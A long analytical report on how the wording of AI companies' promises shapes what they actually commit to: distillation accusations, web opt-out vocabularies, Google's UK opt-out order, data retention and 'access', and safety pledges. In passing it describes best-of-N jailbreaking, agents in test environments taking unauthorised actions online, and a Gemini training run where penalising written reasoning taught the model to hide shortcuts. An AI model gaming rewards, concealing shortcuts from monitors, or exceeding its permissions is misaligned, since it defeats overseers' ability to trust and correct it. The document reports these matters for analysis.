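The US government made similar accusations in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes points out that the published figures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

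China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the US of a double standard. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the fake accounts, concealment and lack of permission, which the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address. Fortune (2026) raised a different double standard by comparing Anthropic's accusations with its agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

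Companies could also treat derived material inconsistently. Anthropic's accusations cover more than copying answers. It alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the scores could guide reinforcement learning, and it lists generating training tasks as another aim of such campaigns. If scores and tasks from Claude transfer something valuable from the model, those that a company derives from a customer's memo can do the same with the memo's contents. A company defending the narrow reading could reply that millions of exchanges can reproduce a model's general abilities, while one memo adds almost nothing to them. That is a fair point about abilities, but a customer with an unpublished idea is worried about the idea, and twenty training examples that all state it may be enough to pass it on.

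Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. In February it cited matching internet addresses, shared payment methods, and request details that it traced to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

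Anthropic gives weaker evidence about what Alibaba did with the answers. It reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between tags. Ordinary users have little reason to do that millions of times, so the instruction is good evidence that Alibaba was collecting the reasoning. Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen model, but that would have happened on Alibaba's computers, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows.

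Other accusers have offered less evidence. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a campaign against its models but gave no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that when American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, researchers objected that there was no evidence.

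Anthropic could at least see millions of requests arriving at its own servers. A customer who suspects a company of distilling a memo into its next model has no such record, because every step happens inside the company.

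## Is reading a text to answer a question a "use" of it?

A company's product can also answer from a text the company never trained on. Suppose the researcher turns the memo into an article for a specialist magazine, published on the open web. When someone asks a chatbot about the subject, the system retrieves the article, and the model writes three sentences that contain its central conjecture. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the company can truthfully say that it did not train on the article. The training data summaries that the EU requires would not reveal the retrieval either, because they don't cover it.

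Publishers reply that retrieval can cost them as much as training, or more. A single article barely affects a model in pretraining, but a retrieval system can find it whenever someone asks the question it answers, even on the day it is published. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures that fit this complaint. Google's users clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time. The comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the whole difference, since Google may show them mostly for questions that a sentence or two can answer.

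If all of this counts as "use", the word also covers cases that few people think the magazine should be able to forbid. A blind reader may have a model describe the magazine's page, and a student may ask for a summary of an article already open on the screen. In both cases, a model reads the article to answer a question.

### The first definitions

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called AI Preferences that is trying to define these words. The group wants website owners to be able to say, in a form that software can read, whether they allow each of a few categories of use. Owners could put their answers in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

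Open Future, a think tank, wrote the original proposal, and its Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) gives the five categories in the July 2025 draft:

- Automated Processing meant analysing text and data to generate information, and it contained all the other categories.
- AI Training meant training any machine-learning model.
- Generative AI Training, a part of AI Training, meant training models that can produce text, images or other synthetic content.
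- AI Use meant giving a text to a trained model as input while the model operates.
- Search meant using a text in a search application that directs people to where the text came from.

The "AI Use" category was originally called "AI inference". The new name was friendlier but less exact, because the draft called every category, including training, a "category of use".

At a meeting in London that July, some participants objected that the category was too broad. They said it could conflict with copyright exceptions and accessibility laws, and that a voluntary signal could later become a legal duty. Others wanted the category because publishers expected to earn money from these uses and because some existing standards already let publishers express a preference about inference. Open Future called the two positions irreconcilable.

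The objectors pointed to the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which already required companies to follow robots.txt. Open Future answered that this requirement covers only training, but accepted that the category risked giving site owners control over almost any interaction that involved AI. The editors added a list of reasons for ignoring a preference, including accessibility, research and education. The list persuaded hardly anyone, and on 8 August 2025 the group's chairs told the editors to take the term out "for now".

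Without it, a magazine that wanted to appear in search results but not in AI summaries had only the crude option of refusing all Automated Processing and then making an exception for Search.

### Defining the output instead

The group's last call (its final round of approval) then failed, according to the chairs' slides for the next meeting, which the IETF published. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the deadline moved from August 2025 to August 2026.

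At that next meeting, in Zürich in the autumn of 2025, several participants, some representing AI developers that also run search engines, argued that the group was defining the wrong thing and should base its categories on what a system displays, regardless of what it does internally. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) describes the proposal that followed. "AI Output" covered using a text to generate anything the system presents to its users, unless someone had supplied the text directly. Search became a special case of AI Output, in which the result had to link to the source and could show only word-for-word excerpts.

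This made the categories much easier to check. The magazine can see from a results page whether there is a link and whether the excerpt matches the article, without knowing which models ran.

But a search company's representative then confirmed that ordinary search today depends heavily on training AI on the pages in its index. A search engine therefore could not honor a site's request to allow search but forbid training. The group decided to let both output categories include "whatever model training is necessary" to produce the output. A separate category covered training foundation models, though nobody defined its scope. Participants used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder name for the search category because people mean such different things by "search" that they could not agree to use the word.

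The proposal did not last. In March, a chair said that "ai-output" had seemed promising in Zürich but had since drawn criticism (IETF minutes, 2026). EDRLab, a digital reading organisation, lists "AI input", "AI use", "AI output" and "AI include" as names for the same category.

### The 2026 drafts

The group met again in Toronto in April 2026. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a long argument about whether training a spam filter should count as AI training. One option covered only models designed to generate content or capable of doing so. Critics saw a possible bait-and-switch, in which a company trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate text. Participants favoured the broader option in a poll, and the group simplified its wording to using a text "in the production or refinement of an AI model". They also agreed to drop the words "weights" and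 "parameters", partly to avoid technical loopholes. On search, 75% voted to remove the requirement that excerpts be "verbatim", so that translations and text-to-speech could qualify.

By August, little of the decision on training remained. The April draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) kept "production or refinement" but limited it to models that can generate content. In August, Keller and Thomson defined training as using a text "to modify the learned parameters" of such a model, which brought back the kind of wording that the Toronto meeting had agreed to drop. A company that uses an article to choose between candidate chatbots has arguably used it in producing a model, but hasn't used it to modify any parameters.

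The August draft had no category for retrieval at all. In September, Keller and Thomson restored AI Use and defined three categories:

- AI Training is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model".
- AI Use is using an asset "as input to a generative AI model", unless the user directly provided it.
- Search is using an asset in an application whose main purpose is to select assets and "direct users to the location of those assets".

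Both drafts include a warning that their contents do not reflect consensus in the group. The table applies each version to two cases. The first is a search result that links to the magazine's article and shows two lines from it. The second is a paragraph that a model writes after the search system fetches the article.

| Version | Link with an excerpt | AI-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Search | AI Use; arguably also Search, if the summary links to the article |
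| August 2025 | Search | Only the general category, Automated Processing |
| Zürich proposal, autumn 2025 | Search, if the excerpt is word for word | AI Output |
| August 2026 | Search | None |
| September 2026 | Search | AI Use |

The excerpt is harder to classify than it looks, for two reasons. First, two lines can contain the whole conjecture, leaving the reader with as little reason to visit the magazine as a summary would. Under the September 2026 draft, such an excerpt still counts as Search if it helps people judge whether the result is relevant. Second, search pages increasingly combine links with generated answers. The August 2025 wording applied only to the parts of an application that direct people to a source, but the September 2026 wording depends on the application's main purpose. If a search engine becomes mainly a tool for answering questions, even its links might no longer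 count as Search.

Whether the summary counts as AI Use depends on how the article reached the model. It does if the system found the article, but not if the reader pasted in the text. If the reader pasted in only the link, the answer is unsettled, because the group has not yet decided whether that counts as providing the article directly. All three routes could produce the same summary, so someone who saw only the summary could not tell whether the company had ignored the magazine's preference.

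Keller and Thomson write that their categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and seek to avoid internal details. That is roughly true of the Search category, but a change in a model's learned parameters is an internal detail that outsiders cannot observe directly. The definition is precise enough for an auditor with access to the company's systems, but a publisher would still have to take the company's word.

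The September draft also lets a preference on Search override one on training. A magazine that refuses AI Training but allows Search has therefore permitted the training of models that serve only the search application and follow the rules on links and excerpts. AI Training also excludes models that only classify, rank or score, so training a safety classifier on the article would not count.

If the magazine refuses training and leaves the other categories blank, its preference on AI Use is "unknown", and the draft sets no default. A developer could follow every preference the magazine stated and still answer questions from its articles. Developers may also ignore the preferences, since the vocabulary does not require anyone to follow them.

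Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for many sites, has a simpler scheme called Content Signals. Its "search" signal covers links and short excerpts but not AI summaries, "ai-input" covers putting a page into a model to answer a question, and "ai-train" covers training and fine-tuning. The September draft makes the same distinction between excerpts and summaries. However, "ai-train" isn't limited to generative models, so it would cover the safety classifier, and "ai-input" has no stated exception for text a user supplies. Open Future took the resemblance between these signals and the Zürich categories as a sign that website owners want to control roughly these activities.

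### Google's controls

Google offers publishers a control called Google-Extended, which they set in robots.txt. It covers both training and "grounding", Google's word for retrieval, but only for products outside search, such as Gemini. It did not originally cover AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, or AI Mode, its conversational form of search.

In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. He confirmed that the search division could train its search AI on text from publishers who had opted out of AI training. Publishers who thought they had opted out of AI training had therefore opted out for only some of Google's products.

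The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, argues that its members have no real choice because they must let Google crawl their pages to appear in search results, and Google then uses the same pages in its AI features. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) largely agreed. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from "training and grounding", both inside and outside search. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* set 3 December 2026 as the start date for most of the order, and 3 March 2027 for a page-by-page control.

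*UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order covers AI output shown to people in the UK, but that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* specify that training includes fine-tuning and explain which control the regulator expects to cover each use.

| Google's use of an article | Control before the order | Control the CMA expects |
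|---|---|---|
| Training for products outside search | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |
| Retrieval for products outside search | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |
| Training for AI features in search | None | Google-Extended |
| Retrieval for AI features in search | No specific control | A separate control, by directory and by page |

Google opposed several parts of this, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google argued that separate switches for training and retrieval outside search would allow "free-riding", because publishers could accept retrieval to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. It also argued that fine-tuning has little to do with publishers' loss of traffic, and that leaving pages out of fine-tuning could make search worse at judging their relevance. Finally, it said page-level controls would require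 crawling pages repeatedly, which would burden both sides.

The free-riding argument has some force, since a model could not summarise an article if no one allowed it to train on anything. But a publisher that accepts retrieval is already giving Google something valuable, and it isn't obvious why the publisher should also have to provide training data. The CMA nevertheless left the two uses outside search under one control, because it had seen no evidence that its aims required separating them. A magazine that wants Gemini to find and cite its articles therefore cannot use Google-Extended to refuse training.

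Publishers reasonably told the regulator that Google could use fine-tuning to get around a publisher's refusal to allow retrieval, by training a model on content it could no longer retrieve. Press Gazette's *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google in UK* quotes a further argument that fine-tuning makes a model's stored information fuller and more current, so readers have less reason to visit publishers' sites. This seems more plausible for recipes and product reviews, which stay useful for years, than for the day's news.

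Google later told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of fine-tuning for models "exclusively used in generating responses" in search's AI features. The order covers "the models used to generate responses", without "exclusively". A model that both ranks pages and writes summaries would therefore be covered by the order but not by Google's description.

The order does not require Google to remove pages it has already added to a model, and the CMA considers it reasonable for Google to obtain withheld pages from open-source datasets if the pages were collected legally. Publishers objected that the legality of such datasets is often disputed. Google may not downrank a site or remove its ordinary snippets for opting out, but it may negotiate with publishers over whether they use the controls. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that new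 Google deals prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. Other publishers may feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews take up the most prominent part of the results page.

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and for AI, partly so that they could see from their own server logs what each one collected. The CMA replied that separate crawlers would give no stronger guarantee that Google respected a publisher's refusal. A page collected for search could still reach Google's AI systems through internal processes, so someone would have to monitor those systems under either arrangement. The CMA chose the controls as the more proportionate option and will rely on regular compliance reports from Google and on its own legal powers to demand evidence.

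## What does "no one can access your data" exclude?

A company can keep every promise about training and still let an employee read the researcher's memo. Promises about access are meant to deal with this, but "access" has at least four meanings:

- Ability: someone at the company has the technical means to read the memo, such as the key that decrypts it.
- Permission: the company's rules allow someone to read it.
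- Reading: a person has actually opened it.
- Processing: software has taken the text as input, for example to score it for rule-breaking.

A company can truthfully deny one kind of access while another exists. A database administrator may be able to open the memo although the rules forbid it, and a reviewer may have permission to open it but never do so. Software can also process every word without anyone seeing the text. Anthropic says that Clio, its tool for finding general patterns in how people use Claude, gives employees no access to raw conversations. That can be true even though Clio processes them.

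Each meaning also takes different evidence to check. Knowing who holds the keys helps establish who could read the memo, and a complete log would show who did, but neither would show what a program did with the text.

### Adobe's pop-up

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, faced complaints about the word "access" in June 2024, when it made customers accept a pop-up before they could keep using its programs. It had changed its terms that February, but many users first learned from the pop-up that Adobe could access their work (Thacker, 2024). The terms allowed access "through both automated and manual methods, such as for content review", according to Tech Edition's *Adobe clarifies AI terms after user backlash*. Users worried that Adobe would claim their work or train AI on it.

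Photoshop has to access a photograph to open it, so Adobe could hardly promise no access. But "access" also covered a moderator looking at the photograph. Adobe explained that it had added more human moderation and needed access only to operate or improve its services, enforce its terms and comply with the law. "Improve" could include training, so the explanation did not rule out training, which was the main worry.

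Adobe then rewrote the terms. The current version, from Adobe (2025), separates the activities that "access" had lumped together:

- Adobe's software opens files so that users can edit them.
- Adobe may automatically scan files on its servers for illegal or abusive material, but does not scan or review files stored on a user's own device.
- It may analyse files on its servers to improve its products, unless the user opts out.
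- People may review files on its servers if the user asks for help, makes the file public or joins a testing or improvement programme, or if someone or something flags the file as illegal or abusive.
- Adobe does not train generative AI on users' files, except those they submit to Adobe Stock, its image marketplace.

This is an improvement, because an artist can now find out when a person might look at a file. Adobe doesn't claim in its terms that its staff are unable to open files on its servers. The promise about training also doesn't cover models that aren't generative. PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024) quoted that promise from a plain-language explainer that was not legally binding, but the current terms include it in the binding text.

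### Zero data retention

An AI company can give a stronger guarantee by not storing customers' text than by making a rule against employees reading it, because such a rule doesn't keep the text from a court. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them, with stated exceptions. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs, including ones users had erased. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because the company had never had their data.

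Zero data retention has exceptions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review them. Some OpenAI features, such as file uploads and stored conversations, keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also store encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating them. Anthropic also keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and its zero-retention agreements normally exclude beta products.

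Most of these exceptions follow from what the features do, since a company can't return a file later without storing it. But a developer who starts using file uploads may unknowingly undo an arrangement that their employer's lawyers negotiated.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Anthropic required that all prompts and outputs for both models be retained for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud platform. Quartz (2026) reported that this overrode zero-retention arrangements some customers had negotiated. Those arrangements still applied to older models, so customers could avoid the new requirement by not using the new models.

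Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as the main example, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 would work is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A classifier that processes each request separately and keeps no record of it can't connect the 300 attempts.

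Anthropic could probably catch crude attacks of this kind by keeping only classifier scores. Its other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, are harder to catch, because each request may look harmless until software compares its text with that of other requests. This is a good reason to keep the text somewhere for a while, but it doesn't show that Anthropic itself has to keep it or that its employees need to read it.

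In the launch announcement, Anthropic made a narrow promise about "new Claude models" and also ruled out using the data for "any non-safety-related purpose", which still allows it to train a safety classifier. In September it said more broadly that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". That statement isn't limited to a particular kind of model, so it should cover classifiers too.

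Anthropic also promised to log "all human access". The log is tamper-proof, and reviewers cannot suppress or modify entries. But "human" leaves out software, so automated systems could process the memo without appearing in the log. Eligible organisations can add audit logs that let them see access themselves, while other customers have to trust Anthropic's records.

According to the retention page, "By default, no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations." The next sentence allows approved reviewers to read conversations through a controlled path, "for example, when content is flagged". So some employees are able to read them, under restrictions, although "no Anthropic personnel can" sounds as if none are. "For example" also means that a flag isn't the only possible reason for a review, and Anthropic doesn't list the others.

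### "30 days" and "at least 30 days"

Two Anthropic help pages differ on how long the company keeps data. According to the retention page, it keeps data "for 30 days" and then deletes it automatically, but according to *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, it keeps data for "at least 30 days" before deleting it.

If the researcher's memo is still in storage on day 45, and no exception applies, Anthropic has broken the first statement but not the second, because "at least" sets no upper limit. Anthropic may have meant only that customers can't choose a shorter period, since the same page calls the rule a "30-day minimum". But the wording dates from June and is still in the November copy.

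The exceptions don't match either. One page exempts data "subject to a safety investigation", while the other exempts anything that automated systems have flagged. The second exception is wider, because a classifier can flag a harmless memo that nobody ever investigates. Anthropic calls such cases rare, but at launch it reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions at most. If every trigger counted as a flag, "rare" would be doubtful, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether it does.

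Forrester noted in June that Anthropic had published a white paper explaining when it would keep data for longer. In July, Anthropic's retention page directed readers to that paper, but by December the page no longer mentioned the paper.

### Customers object

Many businesses could not accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

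Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the objections in more detail. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts with them. Some information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, is also subject to rules about who may see it. A law firm would have a problem even if Anthropic's reviewer were completely trustworthy, because the reviewer isn't allowed to read the file.

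Anthropic changed course in September, when it released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer then has to find people to review the flags.

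Willing quotes Anthropic describing the result as "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is true of Anthropic's storage if the customer keeps all the data, but the data still exists and Anthropic's software still processes it. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that turns on only customer storage has moved its logs without clearly ruling out review by Anthropic's staff.

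Storing each customer's data separately may make some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers spread their work across accounts. If an attacker stole credentials from two companies, each company's storage would hold only part of the evidence, and Anthropic has not explained whether its software would combine the parts.

As of early December 2026, 30-day retention is still the default. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic put the new safeguards into public beta in late November. Under a temporary arrangement that Anthropic can modify or withdraw, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The arrangement doesn't include the Mythos models, and real-time classifiers still run on all traffic.

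### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its own answer to the same problem two weeks before Fable 5.1 came out. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests. The prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's software processes this content. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a suspension.

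OpenAI's staff don't receive the text even if the software flags it, which is a clearer limit than Anthropic's rule that reviewers may read conversations "for example" after a flag. OpenAI still learns that something happened and can act on it. This matters if the customer is misusing the model, since a company planning a cyberattack has little reason to investigate its own alerts.

The August post presented the system as a way to keep offering zero data retention, but OpenAI's developer documentation from late November lets the company make particular models ineligible for it for particular customers, if it tells them in writing. OpenAI may then move those customers to Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", and store their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. People do not review these logs "unless required by applicable law". To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI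 may instead impose Safety Retention, which allows its staff to read flagged content.

| Arrangement | Who stores the memo after the answer? | When may the AI company's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | After a flag, or for other reasons Anthropic doesn't list |
| Anthropic, temporary zero data retention | No one, apart from the stated exceptions | Not after processing, apart from the stated exceptions |
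| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | The customer | Anthropic says no review by its staff is required |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | If the customer shares it |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | If the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | After a flag |

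Software processes the memo under all six arrangements. OpenAI's exception for images that may show child abuse applies as well.

Private Retention makes an exception for reviews required by law. In August, OpenAI wrote that its personnel have no copy of the customer's keys, "so they cannot access the underlying content". If that also holds for these logs, it is unclear how OpenAI's staff could carry out such a review. The exception may refer only to images that OpenAI sets aside when they arrive. Otherwise, OpenAI must have some way to obtain readable text.

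The monitoring software has to decrypt the memo to analyse it, so even without a legal demand, an engineer with no key could read the memo if she could change the software to send her a copy. Customers who control the storage may be able to see in their own logs when the software opened the memo, but not what it did with the text afterwards. To check that, they would need to know exactly which program was running, for example through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running.

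## What do "train", "deploy" and "use" mean in safety and military commitments?

AI companies also promise to stop training a model that becomes too dangerous, to report a model's risks when they release it, or to forbid certain military uses. These promises depend on the same kind of verbs as the promises about customers' data, and breaking them could harm people who have never used a chatbot.

### When would Anthropic pause training?

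Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, describes how the company manages the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. A footnote defined scaling as increasing AI systems' capabilities through more computing power or better algorithms. That definition covers every stage of training.

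Under the policy, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in technique. If a test gave a warning and the necessary security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise training would stay paused until the security was in place.

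Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a similarly broad promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The detailed rules were narrower. If a model needed stricter security than Anthropic had, the company would monitor newer models "in pretraining" and pause training if one became as capable.

But a model can also acquire a dangerous skill later, during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The same passage included a general promise not to train models that matched the first model's capabilities, which seems to cover this case, but it described a check only for pretraining. If a model had finished pretraining within the limits and then learned to help make weapons during reinforcement learning, readers of the opening promise would have expected a pause, even though the detailed rules arguably didn't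 require one.

The policy left such ambiguities to the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Anthropic had already settled one in 2024, when it reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It called the definition of the interval ambiguous, clarified it, and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that rushing makes tests worse, but it was changing a deadline it had missed.

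In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay "AI development and deployment" in only two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
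- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

"Development" is a broader word than "train", but the conditions are hard to meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have the information to tell whether either situation applies. To check, an outsider would have to know what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models.

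| Version | What would Anthropic pause? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Scaling by any method, or deployment | If its safety measures fell behind its models |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Training, though it described a check only for pretraining | If a new model matched one that needed stricter security than Anthropic had |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Development and deployment | In two situations that depend on competitors |
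| 3.4 (July 2026) | Development and deployment | In the same two situations; in others, it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Version 3.4 was still current in early December. Its promise to "strongly consider" a pause is almost impossible to break, because a single meeting to discuss a pause would arguably fulfil it.

The older promise may have been weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a commitment it wouldn't follow. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive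 measures or a pause. But they criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was binding. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself.

The new policy is probably a better guide to what Anthropic will do, but it makes it harder for outsiders to show that Anthropic has broken a commitment. If they learned that Anthropic was training a dangerous model without safeguards, they could no longer point to a sentence that plainly forbade it.

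A pause can also apply to only one stage of training. In late summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A company that pauses only reinforcement learning can keep pretraining its next model. The 2025 policy, by contrast, described monitoring only for pretraining. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

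### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Google says this is why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google nevertheless did so once by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

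Suppose, for example, that a correct answer earns one point and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning loses half a point, but taking the shortcut carries no penalty. A model that reaches the correct answer by the shortcut scores 0.5 if its reasoning mentions the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so it favours reasoning that leaves the shortcut out.

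Did the accident break a promise? It depends partly on what "train on reasoning" means. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each response pushes the weights in a direction that increases

R × Σ log p(t)

Here R is the response's score, p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t, and the sum covers every token the model wrote, including its reasoning. Even if R depends only on the final answer, the update makes the reasoning that led to a good answer more likely. A company that trains a reasoning model this way is therefore always, in the literal sense, training on the model's reasoning. A promise not to train on the reasoning makes sense only if it means that the reasoning doesn't affect R.

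On that reading, Google's accidental penalty would break a promise worded "we do not penalise reasoning", which covers whatever the company does, intentionally or not, but would not break one worded "our policy is not to penalise reasoning". The first wording is more useful to anyone who relies on monitoring, because an accidental penalty makes the reasoning just as misleading as a deliberate one.

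Indirect effects are harder to classify. A company might penalise only final answers that mention a shortcut. Because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning, the model could learn to leave shortcuts out of both, even though the company never scored the reasoning. A company might also distil the affected model into a new one, which would learn from the distorted reasoning without being penalised. In both cases the company would have kept a promise about what it scores, but broken a promise about results, such as one that the model's reasoning will remain a reliable guide to its behaviour. Promises about results are much harder for a company to guarantee.

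Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering Google's mistake on their own, because a 61% drop in openly discussed shortcuts looks like an improvement to anyone who doesn't know about the penalty.

### Which models has a company "deployed" or "released"?

Anthropic uses "deploy" broadly. Its 2025 policy applied deployment standards to use by its own employees as well as by customers. The current policy distinguishes "publicly deployed" from "internally deployed" models and promises risk reports that cover every public model. The reports must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that its risks significantly exceed those in an earlier report, or if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic could therefore use a model for other internal work for months without covering it in a report, if it judged that the model's risks were not significantly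 higher than those already reported.

"Release" is usually narrower. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the "general release" of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That month, the company's chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because a pause in general release doesn't stop Anthropic from training new models, using them internally or giving them to selected partners. Outsiders can also check a pause in general release more easily than a pause in training, because they would notice a new public model but not a new training run.

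Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 caused a dispute over whether an "experimental" model counts as released. Google published no model card with it. A model card is a document that describes a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Fortune (2025) called the omission an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings:

- In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases".
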